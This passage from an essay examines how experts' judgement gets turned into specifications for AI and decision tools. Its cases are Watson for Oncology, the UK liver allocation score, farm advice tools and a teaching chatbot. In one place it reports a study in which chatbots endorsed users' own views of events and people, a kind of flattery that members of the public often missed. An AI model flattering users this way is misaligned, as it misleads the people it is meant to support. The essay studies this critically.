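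Copying an expert's judgement is also difficult. Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on each of their nine experts, and it matched the expert's exact score only 22 to 46 percent of the time. In a separate test, they edited the model directly to include information about each expert, and adding the expert's stated criteria lowered accuracy for seven of the nine. The experts had written these criteria after scoring the proposals, so the criteria may have been partly rationalizations. A larger model might do better, and a school with many members would supply more data than one person.

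Another option is to impose only the limits that every expert accepts and treat everything else as a preference. This is promising where experts differ in style but agree about what is dangerous. In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* (2026), clinicians agreed more about safety than about which answer was better overall. The main weakness of this option is that, like consensus rubrics, it drops any limit that only one expert has noticed. But enforcing every expert's limits could rule out too many answers. If any score below 3 for boundaries ruled an answer out, C's ratings alone would eliminate at least 332 of the 360. When only one expert holds a limit, a sensible compromise is to ask for the reason and keep the limit if the reason is a fact the others had missed.

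Some disagreements are about what the affected person should want, and that person has a good claim to decide. A farmer can choose how much risk of lodging to accept for extra profit, and a chatbot user could say whether they want instructions or room to talk. But people may not notice what is bad for them. In Chi and colleagues' study, members of the public missed 12 of the 30 cases in which both trained raters saw the chatbot endorsing the user's view of events or people. They also found friend-like and therapist-like answers about equally helpful, although the friend-like ones endorsed the user's view more. However, they were judging replies to other people's messages and might react differently to replies to their own.

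Kumar and colleagues had ratings from people who had received support, and on six questions these agreed better with untrained raters' ratings (median kappa 0.33) than with experts' (0.11). The experts may miss something about what feels supportive, or, as Kumar and colleagues suggest, recipients and untrained raters may both be too generous.

When a decision affects other people, or the person is in no state to choose, a hospital board or a regulator could decide. An identifiable body would then have to defend the choice and could revise it. But it may be out of touch with the people affected, as Boston's school committee was over the new start times. Chatbot developers often make these decisions themselves. OpenAI, for example, writes the guides that define good and bad answers in sensitive conversations and asks outside clinicians to review them.

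Developers should keep the individual ratings whichever option they choose. Jafari and colleagues suggest using strong disagreement as a signal that a case needs more cautious behaviour or a human reviewer, and averaging the ratings would hide it. Individual judgements can also show which option fits. The engineer could ask both agronomists how likely the crop is to lodge at 150 and at 180 kilograms. If their estimates differ, trial plots or the agronomists' past predictions can help decide between them. If the estimates are the same and one agronomist is just more cautious, the farmer should choose the ceiling.

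## Where has specification with experts failed in practice?

A developer who consults only a few experts may never find out that others would disagree. Critics made this complaint about IBM's Watson for Oncology, a program that recommended cancer treatments to doctors. But Watson also made mistakes that its own experts would have rejected, and those have a different cause. One way to tell whether a mistake comes from the specification is to imagine a system with unlimited data that does exactly what its developers specified. If that system would still make the mistake, the specification is at fault; otherwise, the problem is in the data or the model.

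### Watson for Oncology

Specialists at Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York helped IBM train Watson by supplying recommended treatments for example patients, and Watson was supposed to make similar recommendations for new ones. In 2018 the medical news site STAT reported on internal slides that a senior IBM health executive had presented the year before. According to STAT's article, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, the slides described "multiple examples of unsafe and incorrect treatment recommendations" and attributed these largely to the training. The specialists and IBM's engineers had used a small number of invented ("synthetic") patients. Only a few specialists, or just one or two according to a summary by Best Practice AI, provided the advice for each type of cancer.

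In the example the press repeated most often, Watson suggested chemotherapy and the drug bevacizumab for a 65-year-old man with lung cancer and severe bleeding. Bevacizumab's label warned that it can cause fatal bleeding. The specialists would presumably never have chosen it for this patient, so a perfect copy of their judgement would have avoided the error. Training Watson on more patients with bleeding might have helped, but consulting more specialists wouldn't have helped much.

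Memorial Sloan Kettering replied that it believed the unsafe advice came from tests of the system and never reached real patients (Advisory Board, 2018). It also said that it had first trained Watson on real patients' data and that IBM decided to switch to synthetic cases. Synthetic cases can be useful because they can cover rare combinations that a hospital's records lack, but only if somebody thinks of those combinations.

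IBM disputed STAT's account. It told Fortune (2018) that Watson for Oncology now covered 13 cancers and that 230 hospitals used its oncology and genomics products. It also cited 11 software updates from the previous year, which had added national guidelines for several cancers. Nobody reported harm to a patient.

National guidelines partly answer the complaint about too few experts. As Gizmodo pointed out, doctors at other hospitals may have been getting the preferences of Memorial Sloan Kettering's doctors. With better data from the same centre, the product would only have copied those preferences more faithfully. A treatment that suits a wealthy New York hospital may be unaffordable elsewhere, or a country's health insurance may not cover it. According to Healthcare Dive, a doctor at a Florida hospital told IBM that they couldn't use the product for most cases.

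In studies abroad, Watson for Oncology agreed with local doctors at very different rates. Somashekhar and colleagues (2018), in *Watson for Oncology and breast cancer treatment recommendations*, reported 93 percent agreement at a hospital in Bengaluru, India. Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Concordance With Watson for Oncology*, found agreement in only about half of colon cancer cases at a South Korean hospital. The two studies covered different cancers and counted agreement differently, so country alone may not explain the gap. Agreement rates also don't show whether Watson or the doctors were right when they differed.

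### How the UK ranks patients for a liver

The UK developed its score for allocating donated livers more carefully. In November 2013, according to *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), a policy of the UK's organ donation body, NHS Blood and Transplant, a working group began comparing ways to offer livers to adults who were not emergencies. It was asked to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joins the list. A year later it recommended ranking patients by transplant benefit, the difference between how long they would live with a particular liver and without a transplant.

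In *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, Allen, Taylor and colleagues describe how statisticians put this into practice. They used past records to build one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant, then simulated the results on patients whose records weren't used to build the models. In simulation, ranking patients by benefit reduced deaths on the list and gained the most years of life, according to *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate*. The National Liver Offering Scheme (NLOS) began using the score in March 2018.

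The score is roughly

(expected survival in the five years after a transplant) − (expected survival in the same five years without one)

A liver goes first to the patient with the highest score. The score is based on 28 facts about the donor and the patient, but the five-year limit matters more than most of them.

In a made-up example, a younger patient would live 3 more years without a liver transplant and 30 with one, while an older patient would live 1 year without and 12 with. The transplant would therefore add 27 years for the younger patient and 11 for the older. If only the first five years count, however, the younger patient gains 2 years (5 − 3) and the older gains 4 (5 − 1), so the older patient gets the liver. A ten-year limit would give gains of 7 and 9, which still favours the older patient. The younger patient comes first only if the limit is longer than 14 years.

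PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025) cites a modelling study that found the same pattern among patients at the Scottish transplant unit. The study compared patients aged 60 or over with those aged 25 to 49, and the two groups had equally severe liver disease on a standard scale.

| Median prediction from the score's models | Aged 60 or over | Aged 25 to 49 |
|---|---|---|
| Survival within five years of a transplant | 1,599 days | 1,573 days |
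| Survival without a transplant | 263 days | 861 days |
| Benefit | 1,317 days | 706 days |

The first row hardly differs between the groups because most patients survive nearly the whole five years. Narayanan, Wang and colleagues argue in *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?* that the score therefore mostly measures how soon someone would die without a transplant. The working group had chosen benefit over need, but the five-year limit made the benefit score close to a measure of need.

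### A warning three years before launch

Narayanan and colleagues quote the developers as explaining that they used five-year data because it was readily available and longer follow-up was not. No expert seems to have decided that life after five years didn't matter.

PSC Support, a charity that represents people with primary sclerosing cholangitis, saw the problem early. Doctors typically diagnose this bile duct disease in patients in their twenties or thirties. In March 2015 the charity replied that transplant benefit was the best model in principle, but that a five-year cap didn't reflect the true benefit (Walmsley, 2015, *New Liver Offering Scheme Proposed*). It also pointed out that younger patients lose more years of life when they die, but the cap stayed.

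The score became a public controversy in 2023, when the Financial Times reported on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old patient. Meredith had used a web calculator built by a surgeon's research team to see how the score treated younger people. A liver specialist told the newspaper that nobody under 45 could score high enough for priority, however ill they were. NHS Blood and Transplant rejected similar claims about people under 40, saying that 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score in three years, and another 285 by other routes. Those figures disprove a total exclusion, but judging whether younger patients got a fair share would also require the number who were waiting.

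The other routes matter because the score doesn't cover every liver. Donors whose hearts have stopped provided about a quarter of the livers transplanted in the scheme's first seven and a half years, and transplant centres choose who receives those livers. PSC Support's *NLOS*, a later statement from September 2025, calls this a lifeline for some of its members because doctors can use it to help patients whom the score disadvantages.

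The scheme's developers can also reply that it did much of what the working group wanted. PSC Support accepts that fewer people have died while waiting, but the improvement has varied from year to year. Before the scheme, 10 to 11 percent of adults died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*. Since then the figure has ranged from 6 to 12 percent. Survival one year after a transplant hasn't changed significantly.

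Preventing deaths on the list favours people who would otherwise die soon, and many of them are older. Maximizing total years of life could favour younger people. The five-year limit hid this conflict by leaving out most of the years a younger patient could gain. If the statisticians had shown the working group pairs of patients like the two above, its members would have had to choose openly between the two aims.

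### Patients with liver cancer

The score's treatment of cancer was a different kind of error. It uses separate models for patients with and without hepatocellular carcinoma, the most common cancer that starts in the liver. Narayanan and colleagues report that changing a patient's record from "no cancer" to "cancer", with everything else the same, raises the predicted survival without a transplant, which lowers the patient's score. Patients with cancer rarely received livers through the score in its first three years.

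Narayanan and colleagues suggest that the cancer patients in the records may have been younger or healthier in other ways. A comment under their essay cites a published reply by Raj and colleagues, who point out that young people with cancer have more stable livers and often do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. This could justify giving some of them lower priority, but it wouldn't explain why adding cancer to an otherwise identical record should lengthen the patient's predicted life.

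The scheme's monitoring committee raised concerns about the small number of offers to cancer patients, and in November 2019 the Liver Advisory Group, which sets the policy, agreed to review them. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, a paper from May 2020, shows how little data the models used, with 660 registrations from 2009 to 2012 for the cancer models and 3,859 from 2006 to 2012 for the others. The statisticians refitted the models to newer records, and a working group judged that the new scores matched clinical opinion for cancer patients but not for everyone else. Part of the difficulty was that most groups of patients were now surviving longer on the list, so estimates from the old records no longer described them.

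The same paper shows the limits of relying on experts to choose the inputs. The designers had included factors for their clinical relevance, without requiring statistical evidence that they predicted survival. On the newer records, only 3 of the 16 patient characteristics in the non-cancer model of post-transplant survival were statistically significant. Some of the other 13 may still matter, because a modest sample can miss small effects, but the model had little basis for distinguishing between patients.

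According to NHS Blood and Transplant's follow-up paper, the statisticians traced some of the unexpected results to the registration year they used as a baseline, and the advisory group agreed to use the most recent years. The new estimates took effect in October 2022, nearly three years after the advisory group agreed to the review. In May 2023 the scheme also stopped counting whether a patient was in hospital. Neither change removed the five-year limit. In April 2025 seven patient groups were still asking whether the 2022 revision had worked for people with cancer.

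### The 2025 review

The patient groups' joint response also asked the scheme to consider suffering that survival data don't measure. Patients described years of exhaustion and itching that made sleep almost impossible, and one described a plan to end their life. The score gives no weight to any of this. The scheme has a separate queue for patients whose main problem, such as severe itching, is poorly reflected in their risk of death. About 10 percent of the livers that reach the routine stage are randomly assigned to this queue, where they are allocated by waiting time. This avoids weighing severe itching against risk of death, but people still had to decide what share of livers the queue would receive.

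A draft from a formal review of the scheme recommended larger changes, and PSC Support responded to it in September 2025. The draft proposed a need-based score that includes quality of life, extra points for some diagnoses, an appeals process and a public calculator. It also recommended that the score no longer use age unadjusted. Because the older and younger patients in the Scottish study were equally ill by the standard measure, removing age might close much of the gap between them. But if older patients do die sooner at the same severity, removing age would also discard a real predictor of death.

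Narayanan and colleagues also mention the option of keeping the prediction but constraining the optimization so that the ages of recipients match what society considers fair. This is the same kind of solution as a separate limit on nitrogen, and someone would have to defend the chosen age distribution.

PSC Support was particularly worried about delay because the review had found earlier changes that the scheme's advisers had agreed to but nobody had implemented in more than five years. Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete by December 2025 and implementation was about to begin. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Summary from Statistics and Clinical Research* records that statisticians were already studying the likely effects of the review's recommendations.

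### Farm tools that growers leave alone

Farmers can ignore a computer's advice. Rose and colleagues (2016) surveyed and interviewed farmers and advisers in the UK for *Decision support tools for agriculture*, and found that many tools were available but uptake was low. They identified 15 factors that affect whether people use a tool, including its ease of use, cost, performance, relevance to the user, and fit with the rules farms must follow.

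Only some of these reasons point to a bad specification. Being hard to use is a design problem and predicting yields badly is a modelling problem, but poor relevance is closer to a specification problem. Suppose a nitrogen calculator recommends a third dose in a week when the contractor is away, or a rate that would make the crop fall over. Its developers may have asked agronomists how wheat responds to nitrogen but never asked growers what stops them from following a recommendation.

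A grower might also ignore a tool whose advice is correct, because gains near the optimum are often too small to justify an evening of entering data. A developer can't tell from low uptake alone which explanation is right, because growers who stop using the tool rarely explain why. The developer would have to find some of these growers and go through a recommendation they rejected.

### Where expertise got lost in building a chatbot

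*Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) shows how a specification can drift away from experts while a team is still building the system. Szymanski spent 12 weeks in 2025 with three developers at an American university who were making a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching. The experts worked mainly as consultants at the university's teaching centre.

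The developers wanted to record real consultations but gave up because recording would require consent and might damage the lecturers' trust. Instead, they built a program that simulated a lecturer, and 18 experts typed replies to it. This produced just over 130 conversations, too few to train the chatbot. The team then generated 1,000 synthetic conversations modelled on these and, for lack of time, trained the chatbot on them without checking them directly.

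Each substitution was reasonable but could limit what the experts showed. One expert said that lecturers sometimes arrive vulnerable and need help that won't put their careers at risk. A program playing a lecturer has no career to lose, so it may never prompt the expert to show how they handle such a conversation. Another expert found the simulated problems so repetitive that they could do only two or three at a time.

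The experts also helped write the grading criteria, in three 90-minute workshops with two experts each. They edited the developers' draft, compared an AI grader's scores with their own judgement and found disagreements. But they couldn't rerun the grader after changing a criterion, so they made only minor edits. Some had trouble remembering to judge the criteria rather than the chatbot.

The experts found rating whole conversations too tedious. The developers took over because they felt they now had a reasonable sense of how the experts would apply the criteria. They adjusted the AI grader's instructions until its results were closer to the ratings by both experts and developers, so they were tuning the grader partly to their own idea of expert judgement.

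The team also looked for criteria that distinguished its chatbot from another model. The technical lead thought a criterion might not be important if nearly every answer got a perfect score on it. That makes sense for comparing two models, but it could remove the limits that experts care about most. For example, every model might pass "never repeats what a lecturer said in confidence" during testing, but a later version could violate it after the team had stopped checking.

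Szymanski and colleagues followed one team and stopped before deployment, so they don't show that the chatbot gave bad advice. But they report that one consultant worried about handing over "tips and tricks" to a system that might replace them, which is a reason experts might hold back. The experts were comfortable contributing because they trusted their own university, and said they would have been less comfortable with a commercial project. A company might therefore get a less complete account from the same people.

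### Sorting the failures by cause

The table applies the test from the start of the section. The causes are judgements made with hindsight, and some failures have more than one.

| Failure or risk | Main cause | Would better data or a better model be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Watson gives one hospital's preferences to others | Too few experts, all from one centre | No |
| Watson suggests a dangerous drug for a bleeding patient | Poor training cases or a weak model | Probably |
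| The liver score stops counting at five years | Loss in translation to a formula | No, because somebody must also choose a longer limit |
| The liver score omits quality of life | An unasked question, since the brief covered only deaths and survival | No |
| The liver score predicts longer survival with cancer | Data from two different groups of patients | Yes |
| The liver score relies on old survival records | Conditions that later changed | Yes, if somebody keeps updating it |
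| A farm tool recommends something impractical | Probably an unasked question | No |
| A chatbot team drops criteria that every model passes | Loss in translation to a test | No |

These categories don't cover everything that went wrong with the liver score. The right people raised a correct objection in writing three years before launch, so more elicitation would not have helped. The designers needed a procedure that required them to test each objection and publish the result. Boston's school planners had a similar problem at the Henderson School, where the plan broke a limit the district had already promised to respect.

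Testing the objection to the liver score would have been easy. Someone could have entered two patients who differed only in age, then two who differed only in whether they had cancer, and asked liver specialists and patients whether the results made sense. Meredith did something close to this with the web calculator. PSC Support wants the new scheme to include a calculator, partly because patients can't appeal against a score they can't see.
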